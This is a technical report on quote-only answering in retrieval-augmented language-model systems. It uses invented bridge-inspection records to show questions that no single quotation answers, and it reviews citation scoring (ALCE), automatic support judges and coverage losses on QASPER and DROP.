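# Answering questions that no single quotation supports

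## What quote-only answering is and which questions it leaves out

Quote-only answering is a rule for systems that answer questions from documents. The system may assert only what a word-for-word quotation from one of its documents states. Designers apply the rule to large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to write one likely word after another. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false or has no basis in the documents they were given. Researchers call this error hallucination. Hallucinated statements read just like accurate ones, so a quotation next to each statement helps by giving the reader a text to compare it with.

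Documents often contain enough information to answer a question that no single sentence answers, such as what several listed amounts add up to or whether two recorded facts are consistent. A system that follows the quote-only rule must leave such a question unanswered or return only the quotations. Whether the rule is worth having depends on how often such questions arise and whether a looser rule would be as easy to check.

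### How a system finds documents and cites them

Most systems of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the usual form. Software first extracts the text of a document collection and splits it into passages called chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of passages with similar content, and a database stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it too, and the system fetches the chunks whose vectors are most similar. The system inserts these chunks into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, and the language model uses them to write its answer. The language model plays no part in this search, but in a newer variant, agentic RAG, it decides what to look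 for and calls search tools to find it. In both forms, an answer can fail because the right passage never reached the prompt.

With retrieval alone, readers cannot see which passage supports which sentence. Designers have to add a mechanism for that, as Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers. The most common mechanism is an in-text citation, which usually points to a whole document (43% of the studies) or a paragraph (40%), and seldom to a single sentence (12%). Only 13% of the papers use quotations.

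Commercial products have moved towards finer references. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a developer feature of its Claude models, describes how software splits each document into sentences and returns the answer in blocks, each of which can contain a claim and the exact passages cited for it. The model only indicates where a passage is, and the software extracts the text, so Anthropic guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents provided. This is looser than quote-only answering because the guarantee does not cover the claim, which the model still writes in its own words and which may say more than the cited passage does.

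In this report, a source is a document that the system received or retrieved and may cite. A span is a continuous stretch of a source's text, copied word for word.

### Why some designers require word-for-word quotation

The case for exact copying is that a program can do part of the checking. It can establish whether a span occurs in a source by comparing strings of characters, without judgement. The reader then has to decide only whether the span is relevant and whether its context changes its meaning. If the system rewords the passage, the reader must also check the rewording. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, timed 31 paid annotators as they checked answers to 480 questions. Compared with answers made of quotations, annotators needed over 40% longer per sentence when the language model GPT-4 had paraphrased the quotations, and up to three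 times as long when GPT-4 had answered without sources and software had added citations afterwards. The models in that experiment are old, but the delay comes from the reader having to compare the answer with its sources, so a better model would not obviously remove it.

"Word for word" can be defined more or less strictly. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it has at least two words and eight characters and forms one continuous span in the cited passage, after the code standardizes dashes, quotation marks and spacing. The system drops any assertion left without a valid quotation. *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, found a test this strict unworkable. Its model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied and skipped the text between, as a lawyer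 might, and a plain comparison would have classed the result as fabricated. *GRACE* therefore added a category for "assembled" quotations, in which every fragment occurs in the statute. This is sensible for statutes, but a system that chooses which fragments to join is doing some composing as well as quoting.

The model can also choose a passage and leave an ordinary database lookup to fetch it, so that the quoted words never pass through the model. Yeung proposed this for healthcare in *Deterministic Quoting*, with the guaranteed text displayed on a blue background. The software developer Willison (2024) considers it the only way to be certain that the model has not altered the quotation. Both Yeung and Willison warn that the model may still choose the wrong passage.

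Checking whether quotations were copied accurately does not address that problem. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), which tests a small model on aviation reports, defines the "grounding rate" as the share of generated spans that match the source exactly. A model could reach 100% with spans that have nothing to do with its conclusions.

Current systems attach exact quotations to their claims far more often than those quotations fully support them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen language models 222 medical questions and the relevant sections of American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Most of the models did so for over 90% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 reached 98.0%, but its quotations supported every detail of the claim in only 37.1%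 of cases. The best of the fourteen on this measure, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. The unsupported detail is typically small. One answer advised low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the attached quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning the week. Another language model made these judgements, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70. Most of the missing details were not invented, since the researchers could fully support 85.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims when they searched the sections it had read. Under quote-only answering, the system that gave the aspirin advice would have had to quote another passage for the twelve weeks or leave them out.

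The strictest systems write no sentences of their own. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) present one that answers questions by showing the user only spans from more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. They call it hallucination-free, which is true in the sense that every displayed word comes from a paper. But the system can still select irrelevant text or miss relevant text. On a small test of 100 pairs of question and passage, 65% of the words that their best model highlighted were words that human annotators had marked as relevant, and it found 45% of all the words the annotators had marked.

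### GopherCite

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made an early and well-documented attempt to train a model to quote. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* describes how they built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The system sent the user's question to Google Search and gave the model long extracts from the pages it found. The model then wrote a single line in a fixed syntax, with percent signs and brackets separating a claim, the title of a document and a quotation from it. Asked about the dog in *Scooby-Doo*, it gave the claim "A Great Dane dog", the title of the page and the sentence that introduces the "talking Great Dane". A program used the syntax to recognise where the quotation began, and from there it let the model write only words that continued an exact passage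 of the document, so the model could not misquote it.

Human raters judged whether each response was "plausible" and whether it was "supported". A response was plausible if it would be a reasonable reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation alone was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. A response can easily meet one criterion without the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page to that effect. Raters found the reply supported but not plausible.

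Menick and colleagues used 33,242 rated pairs of responses to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people will prefer. The system could then write up to 64 candidate answers and show the one with the highest predicted score. Raters judged its best answers both supported and plausible for 80% of 115 short factual questions that people had typed into Google, and for 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. The reference answers that came with the factual questions, shown with their own evidence, scored 83.5%, so the system was close to the human level on easy questions. Because the samples were small, each figure has a margin of error of about six or seven points. The reward model received the quotation without the page around it, so it could not detect when the context changed the meaning.

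GopherCite could also decline to answer, showing the user "I don't know" if its best candidate answer scored below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, the share of good answers among those attempted rose by roughly ten points, to about 90% for the factual questions and 80% for the explanations. The threshold screened out answers that people would probably dislike for any reason, so it did not separate questions that a quotation could answer from those it could not.

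That distinction mattered on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible when they could see the quotations. They judged only 22.2% truthful and informative when they compared the answers with those supplied in the dataset, without seeing the quotations. Plain Gopher, which doesn't quote, gave truthful and informative answers 21.2% of the time. More of its answers were truthful (31.0% against GopherCite's 22.4%) because it gave definite answers less often.

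Some of the false answers came from reading a source too literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them", from a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they saw the problem but marked the answers as supported because the source they were shown did support them. Better instructions to raters might have fixed this particular problem.

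Menick and colleagues point to a deeper cause: requiring quotes favors false answers that appear in sources over true ones that nobody has written down. The true answer to the Red Bull question is that no wings grow, but the system has nothing to quote for it if no page in the search results states it, while the slogan is easy to find. The problem disappeared when a source refuted the misconception. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that debunks the ten-percent myth.

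GopherCite gave one quotation per answer, and Menick and colleagues acknowledged that this could not support every claim. Some claims need several pieces of evidence, or an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and the syntax had no place for either. Other true claims follow from the documents, but no short quotation supports them. One example is the negative claim "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would require quotations covering the occupations of every president. For such claims they suggested debate, in which an opposing system looks for a counterexample. They expected statistical claims, such as that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam", to need something stronger than debate.

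GopherCite's limit of one quotation was a design choice made in 2022, and later designs have dropped it. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could attach any number of quotations. GopherCite's other limits still apply to newer quote-only systems, because no model, however good, can copy a sentence that no document contains.

### Five questions about a town's bridges

Accurate quotations can contain everything needed for an answer and still not state it. Worledge and colleagues asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The response consisted of four correct quotations showing that one director was Argentine and the other British, but it didn't include the answer, "no".

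A small set of records shows how many forms this can take. The records and the town and people in them are invented. Suppose a system may cite only these records.

- **R1:** "Dana Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March 2025."
- **R2:** "Holt's inspector's licence expired on 31 January 2025."
- **R3:** "Repairs cost 40,000 euros in 2023, 70,000 euros in 2024 and 55,000 euros in 2025."
- **R4:** "Engineers found cracks in Alder Bridge."
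- **R5:** "Engineers found cracks in Birch Bridge."

A resident of the town might well ask all of the following.

| Question | Records that bear on it | What an answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| When did Holt inspect Alder Bridge? | R1 | Quotation |
| Did Holt hold a licence on that day? | R1, R2 | A connection between two records |
| What did the repairs cost in total? | R3 | A calculation |
| Did Holt renew the licence? | R2, which does not mention renewal | A conclusion from absence |
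| Are the town's bridges cracking? | R4, R5 | A generalization |

Only the first question has an answer that the system can copy. For the second, the inspection date is in one record and the expiry date is in another, and neither record mentions the other's subject. Whether two records can together support an answer that neither supports alone is the problem of joint support. The question about repair costs is difficult because the resident wants an amount that appears nowhere, not because the evidence is scattered, since the three amounts in the record are all in one sentence. No record addresses the question about renewal, so the system can rely only on the absence of a relevant record, as with the question about presidents and AI research. The last question is about the town's bridges as a group, but each relevant record covers only one bridge, and nothing in the file gives the number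 of bridges in the town.

A system that strictly followed the rule could reply to the second question by printing R1 and R2 one below the other. That whole reply would pass the program's check, but the resident would still have to work out the answer.

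## When several quotations together support a claim

If a system is to tell the resident that Holt's licence had expired before the inspection, its designers need a way to decide whether R1 and R2 together support that conclusion, because checking each record separately can't show whether they do.

### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that much later work on citations builds on. Passages support a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to these passages, [claim]", at whatever level of confidence the designers have chosen.

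The main example is a Wikipedia paragraph about the musician George Harrison. It gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of his first solo album, November 1968, but not his age at the time. It is still correct to say that, according to the paragraph, he was 25 when the album came out. The test therefore allows conclusions that require some reasoning, including arithmetic. The passages may also come from different places.

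A claim must be complete before anyone can test it. In a conversation, a system might answer "he was 25 years old", which names neither the man nor the occasion. Rashkin and colleagues instead test the full paraphrase, "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." Their annotators first judged whether they could understand the system's sentence without seeing the source, because people who have read the source tend to fill the gaps themselves.

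The test checks whether a claim follows from a text, even if the text is wrong. GopherCite's answer that Red Bull gives you wings passes because it follows from the drink's slogan.

### Where support and entailment differ

Entailment is the strictest form of support, because it requires that the claim must be true if the cited text is true. Many claims pass the "according to" test without meeting this standard. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Most readers would accept that, according to the passage, the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. But the passage does not mention that these three films make up the trilogy, and it specifies the theatrical edition for only one of them. The reader supplies both points as bridging premises, unstated assumptions that connect the text to the conclusion.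 Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case because readers differ in what they know and the annotators were told not to add their own assumptions.

The bridge records contain the same kind of gap. If R1 and R2 are about the same Holt, they entail that Holt's licence had expired before Holt inspected Alder Bridge. They do not entail that Holt had no valid licence on the day of the inspection, because Holt could have renewed the licence in February. Many readers would still accept this stronger claim from the two records.

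If R1 and R2 entail a claim, no further record can change that, but further records can undermine support that falls short of entailment. For example, if another record showed that Holt renewed the licence on 3 February, the records together would no longer support the claim that Holt was unlicensed in March. A system that accepts this weaker support therefore has to check text beyond the passages it cites.

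Rashkin and colleagues told the annotators to reject any claim that misrepresents its source through misleading wording or missing context. In this respect, their standard is stricter than entailment. Suppose a record reads "Engineers found cracks in Alder Bridge, all of them in the paint." It entails that engineers found cracks in the bridge, but an annotator following these instructions should reject a summary that says only that.

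### Joint support and minimal sufficient sets

R1 and R2 give joint support to the claim that Holt's licence had expired before the inspection, since neither supports it alone.

A set of spans is sufficient for a claim if the spans together support it. It is a minimal sufficient set if no smaller selection from it is enough. R1 and R2 form a minimal sufficient set for the claim about the expired licence. If we add R5, the record about cracks in Birch Bridge, the set is still sufficient but is no longer minimal.

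A claim can have more than one minimal sufficient set. Suppose the town's file also contains a sixth record, R6: "The register lists Holt's licence as expired since 31 January 2025." R1 and R2 are still enough to support the claim, and so are R1 and R6. R1 is necessary because it is the only record of the inspection, but either R2 or R6 can complete the set.

### Union, intersection and concatenation

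In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test set, CAQA, around the different ways passages can combine. They started from Freebase, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. Their software selected the facts needed to answer a question, and ChatGPT rewrote them as short passages. Since this selection identified the facts each answer required, the software could label 161,174 examples without human annotators.

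| Pattern | How the passages combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single | One passage gives the answer | A passage identifies the radio programme to which an episode belongs |
| Union | Each passage independently gives part of the answer | One passage gives Rick Scott's first university and another gives his law school |
| Intersection | Facts about different things lead to the same answer | Rick Scott and Sharice Davids both studied at the University of Missouri–Kansas City |
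| Concatenation | The facts form a chain | The official languages of Mohammad Najibullah's country |

In the concatenation example, the claim is that Pashto and Dari are the official languages of the politician Mohammad Najibullah's country. One passage describes him as president of Afghanistan from 1986 to 1992, and the other lists Pashto and Dari as Afghanistan's official languages. Afghanistan connects the two passages, but the claim doesn't mention it. Multi-hop questions, which require connecting facts stated in different places, often have this form.

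Union is the easiest case for a judge to assess, because each passage fully supports its own part of the answer. If the passage about Scott's law school were missing, the statement about his first university would still be supported. In a chain, the whole claim is unsupported if either passage is missing.

Automatic construction left some errors. Hu and colleagues illustrate intersection with a question about who designed both the Macintosh 128K and the NeXT computer. The answer given is Steve Jobs, but the cited passage names Jerry Manock as the Macintosh's designer. Two annotators checked 100 of the texts ChatGPT wrote. One found that 92 stated all the underlying facts correctly, and the other found that 95 did.

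### How ALCE scores citations

A program that scores citations has to decide whether a group of passages together supports a sentence and whether each passage contributes. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark with a formula for each decision. Both formulas use a natural language inference model, which is trained to predict whether one text entails another. In the formulas, φ(text, statement) is 1 if the model predicts that the text entails the statement and 0 if it does not.

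For a statement *s* that cites a group of passages *C*, the scores are:

- **Citation recall** of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Citation precision** of a passage *c* is 0 if the recall of *s* is 0. It is also 0 if *c* is "irrelevant", meaning that φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 1.

The program joins the passages in *C* into one text before it computes φ, so the recall formula allows for joint support. It then averages recall over the statements in an answer and precision over the citations.

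Suppose the claim that Holt's licence had expired before Holt inspected Alder Bridge has R1, R2 and R5 as its citations, and that φ makes no mistakes. The three records together entail the claim, so recall is 1. R1 records the inspection and R2 gives the expiry date. The claim needs both, so both count as relevant. R5 does not entail the claim alone, and R1 and R2 entail it without R5, so R5 scores 0. Precision is therefore 2/3, which is fair because only two of the three citations are useful.

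If R6, which repeats the expiry date from the register, replaces R5, recall is still 1 and R1 is still necessary. But R2 does not entail the claim alone, and R1 and R6 entail it without R2, so R2 scores 0. R6 also scores 0, because R1 and R2 entail the claim without it. Precision falls to 1/3, although every citation is now useful. The system would have scored better by citing the cracks in Birch Bridge, and it could raise its precision to 1 by deleting either R2 or R6.

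This result follows from the published wording but conflicts with what Gao and colleagues intended. They chose not to require a minimal set of citations, because writers often cite extra sources for credibility and readers may welcome them for important claims such as medical advice. Their formula allows extra citations when each passage is enough by itself, since φ(*c*, *s*) is then 1 and the passage cannot be irrelevant. But it wrongly marks down a repeated passage that supports only part of the claim, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. They describe an alternative by Liu and colleagues, in which human annotators can mark a citation as giving partial support, but they knew of no model that could make that judgement reliably.

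Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, noticed the same problem and proposed a different definition of relevance. A citation is relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if adding it to some insufficient group of the other citations makes that group sufficient to support the statement. R2 and R6 are both relevant because each supports the statement when combined with R1. R5 is not relevant because adding it never makes an insufficient group sufficient.

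| Records cited | Recall | Precision, ALCE | Precision, revised definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R1, R2, R5 (irrelevant) | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| R1, R2, R6 (repeats R2) | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Under strict entailment, the revised definition selects exactly the citations that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. If adding a citation makes an insufficient group sufficient, every minimal sufficient set within the enlarged group must contain that citation. The definition is therefore a sound repair as Qian and colleagues explain it in words, but their printed formula omits the condition that the group must be insufficient beforehand. Taken literally, the formula also counts R5 as relevant, because R1 and R2 still entail the claim after R5 is added.

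The choice of definition can change a model's score considerably. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the revised scoring raised GPT-3.5's precision from 51.9% to 67.6% for the same answers. But on another dataset, precision fell by several points for every model Qian and colleagues had trained for the task. A more generous definition cannot lower a score, so their two scoring programs must also have differed in some other way.

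Researchers have continued to use the ALCE scores. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a small add-on model that attaches citations to answers written by a much larger one. The add-on model's citations had higher precision than the large model's own (65.9% against 58.1%) but lower recall (54.8% against 61.4%). A system would also gain precision by leaving out repeated evidence, so higher precision does not necessarily mean better chosen citations.

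### How well automatic judges recognise support

The worked case assumed that φ is always right. In practice a model makes this judgement, and Gao and colleagues compared its results with human annotations. The automatic scores matched the annotators' in 85.1% of cases for recall and 77.6% for precision. When the program marked a citation as irrelevant, the annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time, which they attribute to the model's inability to recognise partial support. Their questions do not cover multi-hop or mathematical reasoning, so these rates may not hold for chains.

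*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined examples from seven datasets into a general test for automatic judges. Each judge received a claim and all its evidence joined together, and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. Half the claims were supported, so guessing would give about 50%. Even a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored only about 80% on macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported claims equally.

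Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. In over 66% of them, the model missed a detail or failed to make a simple inference. Another 26.8% arose because the annotators had the whole web page while the model had only an extract, so some of the model's verdicts may have been reasonable given the extract. GPT-3.5's scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem with extracts affects any system that shows short quotations.

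CAQA shows how judges performed on each pattern. The judges labelled the evidence for each answer as supportive, partially supportive, contradictory or irrelevant. The table gives Hu and colleagues' micro-F1 scores, which here equal the percentage of examples labelled correctly.

| Judge | Single | Union | Intersection | Concatenation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.5 | 61.6 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.6 | 58.8 | 47.0 | 59.1 |
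| Qwen-2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 59.3 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Vicuna (13 billion parameters), trained on CAQA | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 84.7 |

GPT-4 did much worse on chains than on single passages. Showing it one example of each label raised its score on single passages to 74.5% but lowered its scores on union and intersection. Hu and colleagues conclude that judges generally do worse when they have to combine passages. That is true of the GPT models, but Qwen scored nearly the same on every pattern, and some other open models did slightly better on chains than on single passages.

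The judges had the most trouble with partial support, which they often labelled as full support. For chains, Hu and colleagues had created these examples by deleting one fact, so a judge that made this mistake was accepting a chain with a missing fact. Hu and colleagues found that words shared by the answer and the passage could mislead a judge. Given a claim about a video game's soundtrack, for instance, judges often accepted a passage that mentioned the game but only named its designer.

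Training on CAQA nearly eliminated errors on CAQA itself, but the improvement did not carry over well to ALCE. The trained Vicuna model scored only 38% on 215 hand-labelled ALCE answers. Further training on 800 ALCE examples raised this to 52%.

All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores probably understate what current models can do. Zhang and colleagues used a newer judge in 2026, but they compared it with human annotators on too small a sample to establish how it handles each pattern. Anyone choosing a judge today would have to test it separately on claims that need several passages, because an overall score can hide a weakness on chains.

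### Why checking small facts one by one can fail

To make the judge's task easier, many systems split a sentence into small facts and check each one separately. This works well for union. For example, "Scott attended the University of Missouri–Kansas City and Southern Methodist University" divides into two facts, each with its own passage.

The claim about Najibullah's country cannot be split this way because it is already a single fact. Neither passage supports it alone, so a program that compares it with one passage at a time will reject it twice, even though the two passages together are enough. The program could find the support by checking that Najibullah was president of Afghanistan and that Afghanistan's official languages are Pashto and Dari. But the original sentence does not name Afghanistan, so the program could not get these two facts by splitting it and would first have to introduce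 the country.

Splitting can also let a false claim through. One example is the sentence "Holt inspected Alder Bridge on 3 March 2025, before the licence expired on 31 January 2025." If the program extracts only the two dated events, R1 confirms the inspection and R2 confirms the expiry, but neither extracted fact contains the word "before", which is the error.

Splitting a claim does less harm if the judge gets all the evidence when checking each small fact. Hu and colleagues tested this on CAQA. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's overall score rose from 66.4% to 71.6%. Its score rose from 44.9% to 61.7% on intersection but fell from 55.9% to 54.2% on chains. Without examples, its overall score hardly changed. The comparison may also rest on a small sample, since nine of the ten scores reported for union are exact multiples of 1/16.

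Newer methods can still treat passages separately. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes one with a statistical guarantee. A model scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports a claim, and the method uses labelled examples to set a cut-off score. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, the passages above the cut-off should include at least one supporting passage for at least 90% of claims. This holds only if the search found such a passage and the new claims resemble the labelled ones. On 2,000 claims based on Wikipedia, the method succeeded for 92.1% of those that had supporting passages and returned 3.26 passages on average.

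Such a guarantee helps little with a chain. If a passage must be sufficient alone to count as "supporting", no passage supports the claim about Najibullah's country and the guarantee does not apply. If annotators had marked both passages as supporting, the method could return the one about his presidency, omit the one about languages and still count as successful. Jenkins and Cardei offer a stricter version that aims to return every passage marked as supporting. It did so for 91.6% of the claims, compared with 45.7% for the basic version, but the average number of passages returned rose to 8.31. Both versions score each passage separately, and they acknowledge that the method does not model claims that need several passages together.

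## How much is lost when only quoted text may be asserted

Joint support matters in practice only if a good share of questions depends on it. The measure to use is a rule's coverage, which is the percentage of questions answerable from the sources that the rule lets a system answer. If 200 questions can be answered from a set of documents and a rule permits answers to 120 of them, its coverage is 60%. Questions that can't be answered from the documents are excluded because no rule would help with them.

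Coverage is easy to confuse with citation coverage, the share of sentences in an answer whose claims are all supported by their citations. A system that answers one of the 200 questions with a perfect quotation and refuses the rest has 100% citation coverage but 0.5% coverage.

### Why counting answers that are spans is not enough

The simplest way to estimate coverage is to count the answers that appear word for word in a source, but an answer can appear there even though no single span entails the claim it makes. An answer can also follow from one span, or from several together, without appearing in any of them. The bridge records show these combinations.

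| Question | Answer | Is the answer a span? | What entails the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did Holt inspect Alder Bridge? | 3 March 2025 | Yes | R1 |
| Which of the three years had the highest repair costs? | 2024 | Yes | R3, after a comparison |
| What did the repairs cost in total? | 165,000 euros | No | R3, after an addition |
| Which bridge did Holt inspect after the licence had expired? | Alder Bridge | Yes | R1 and R2 together |
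| Had the licence expired before the inspection? | Yes | No | R1 and R2 together |

Strict quote-only answering covers only 20% of the questions, because a record states the whole claim only for the first of the five. Three of the five answers are spans, but counting all three would overstate coverage at 60%. For example, R1 contains the words "Alder Bridge" but does not mention the licence. The answer to a multi-hop question is often a name that appears in a source, while the evidence that it is the right name is spread over two.

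### What QASPER and DROP record

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) presented QASPER, a set of 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language technology. Regular readers of such papers wrote the questions after seeing only a title and abstract. Other readers answered them from the full paper, marked the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer, and recorded whether they had copied the answer or written it themselves.

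*Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) reports 7,993 answers. Readers copied 4,142 from the source papers, wrote 1,931 in their own words, gave 1,110 as "yes" or "no", and marked the other 810 as unanswerable. Copied answers make up 58% of the 7,183 not marked unanswerable, so counting by answer form would put the loss at 42%.

That figure could be too high, because a reader who wrote an answer might have been able to quote a sentence instead, and a single sentence can settle a yes-or-no question. It could also be too low, because the evidence for a copied answer may be in several places. Dasigi and colleagues report that 55.5% of answers based only on text needed evidence from more than one paragraph. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) puts the share at 43%, but it counted questions instead of answers and excluded some types of question.

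An answer may be both reworded and spread over several paragraphs, so the two kinds of loss overlap to an unknown degree. At most 45% of QASPER's answers are both copied and based on a single paragraph by the original count, and at most 57% by the later one. Strict quotation would therefore cover roughly half of these questions at best, unless many of the reworded answers had a quotable equivalent or many of the scattered ones were lists whose items a system could quote separately. A more precise estimate would not be justified, because when Dasigi and colleagues checked the answers to 100 questions, they judged only 75.8% of them correct.

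The loss looks larger in DROP, a collection of 96,567 questions about Wikipedia passages. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked paid workers to write questions that require operations such as adding, counting or sorting. A program labelled 66.1% of the answers in the training portion as numbers. In a sample of 350 questions, subtraction was the most common operation, at 28.8%, and questions needed 2.18 spans on average.

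Some DROP questions have a name as the answer but still require a calculation. One asks which kicker kicked the most field goals in a football game. The passage names John Kasay several times but never says that he kicked the most, so the reader has to count.

In *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions*, Segal, Efrat and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of limiting a model to one span of text per answer. In the DROP dataset, questions with single-span answers outnumber those with multi-span answers by seven to one. On the multi-span questions, a model limited to one span got none exactly right, while a model that marked each word as inside or outside the answer got 56 to 57% exactly right.

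Their main example also shows that a sentence can contain the answer string without supporting the answer. The question is who received over 50% of the vote in a county, and the answer is Barack Obama and George W. Bush. The passage names Obama twice, once with 48.4% in 2012 and once with 50.5% in 2008. A program that looks for his name will accept either sentence, although only the one about 2008 supports the answer.

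A designer can't use any of these proportions to estimate how often users will ask such questions. Dua and colleagues chose passages with many numbers and let workers submit a question only if an older model got it wrong. QASPER's question writers had to avoid anything that the abstract already answered. These choices make the tests harder and the apparent loss larger.

Natural Questions consists of real Google Search queries, so it should be closer to ordinary use. But Segal and colleagues list it among the datasets that restrict an answer to one span, so counting its answer forms would mostly measure that restriction. Worledge and colleagues collected some human ratings of quoted answers to its questions, and these ratings are more informative than that count.

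### The study of five levels between quoting and free writing

Worledge and colleagues defined five levels of freedom for a system that cites sources. In the table, *u* is a sentence of the answer and *Q* is the set of quotations it cites. A single arrow means the left side entails the right, and a double arrow means each entails the other.

| Level | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Extractive | *u* is a quotation |
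| Quoted | *Q* ⇔ *u*, and *u* contains every quotation in *Q* inside quotation marks |
| Paraphrased | *Q* ⇔ *u* |
| Entailed | *Q* ⇒ *u* |
| Abstractive | *Q* ⇒ the cited claims in *u*, which may also contain uncited claims |

The double arrow excludes most conclusions. R1 and R2 entail that Holt's licence had expired before the inspection, but nobody could work out the two dates from that statement. The statement contains less information than its evidence, so it can be asserted only at the entailed level or beyond.

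The 480 questions fell into four groups. The first contained Natural Questions queries, and the second contained queries of the same kind with "Explain to a third-grader" in front. The third came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and the fourth asked for medical advice. Worledge and colleagues searched the web for sources for the first two groups and used the datasets' own sources for the other two.

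The extractive system showed a list of search results of about 1,000 characters each. For the quoted level, GPT-4 wrote ten answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the fewest unquoted words. On average, 82% of the words in these answers were quoted. GPT-4 then rewrote each quoted answer for the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive levels without seeing the sources again. This is a good design because better evidence could not explain any advantage the entailed answers had. In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources and Google's Vertex software added citations afterwards. The seventh was the public version of Google's Gemini from August and September 2024.

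| System | Average words per answer | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 15% |

Worledge and colleagues report the last two percentages themselves. The other four follow from their counts of unsupported sentences.

The paper emphasises that citation coverage fell by over 50% between the search results and GPT-4 with Vertex. The drop of about five percentage points from quoted to entailed answers is more relevant to the choice between quotation and inference. Support fell much further when a system could add claims of its own or look for citations after writing.

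But the unsupported sentences became harder to spot. In the quoted answers, 68% of the unsupported sentences had no citation, which a reader can see at once. In the entailed answers, 67% of them had relevant citations that supported only part of the sentence, so a reader would have to open each source to notice.

Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 3 for perceived utility, which covered whether it addressed the question, was concise and had a suitable style. They did not judge whether it was true. Utility rose by "over 200%" from the search results to GPT-4 with Vertex. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't more than triple, so this percentage presumably comes from a rescaled score. The results are clearer for quoted answers that received less than the top rating. The paraphrased versions of these answers received the top rating in 65.4% of cases, and the entailed versions in 89.6%.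 Some of the quoted answers would probably have scored higher if a second person had rated them, but this could not explain why the entailed versions did so much better than the paraphrased ones.

For the third-grader questions, utility rose at each step, because simpler words helped even before any inference. For the multi-hop questions, paraphrasing brought no gain, and utility rose only at the entailed level. The question about the two film directors shows why. The paraphrased answer reworded all four quotations at greater length, describing one film as "helmed by" its director, but still did not say whether the two men came from the same country. The entailed answer began with "No" and gave their nationalities.

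The main argument for allowing only quotations is the time it takes to verify an answer. However, Worledge and colleagues measured that time per sentence, and entailed answers have fewer sentences. Their counts cover 776 sentences from entailed answers and 1,381 from quoted ones. If both counts come from the same questions, entailed answers would take no longer to check overall even if each sentence took almost 1.8 times as long as a quoted one.

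### How often the conclusion was missing

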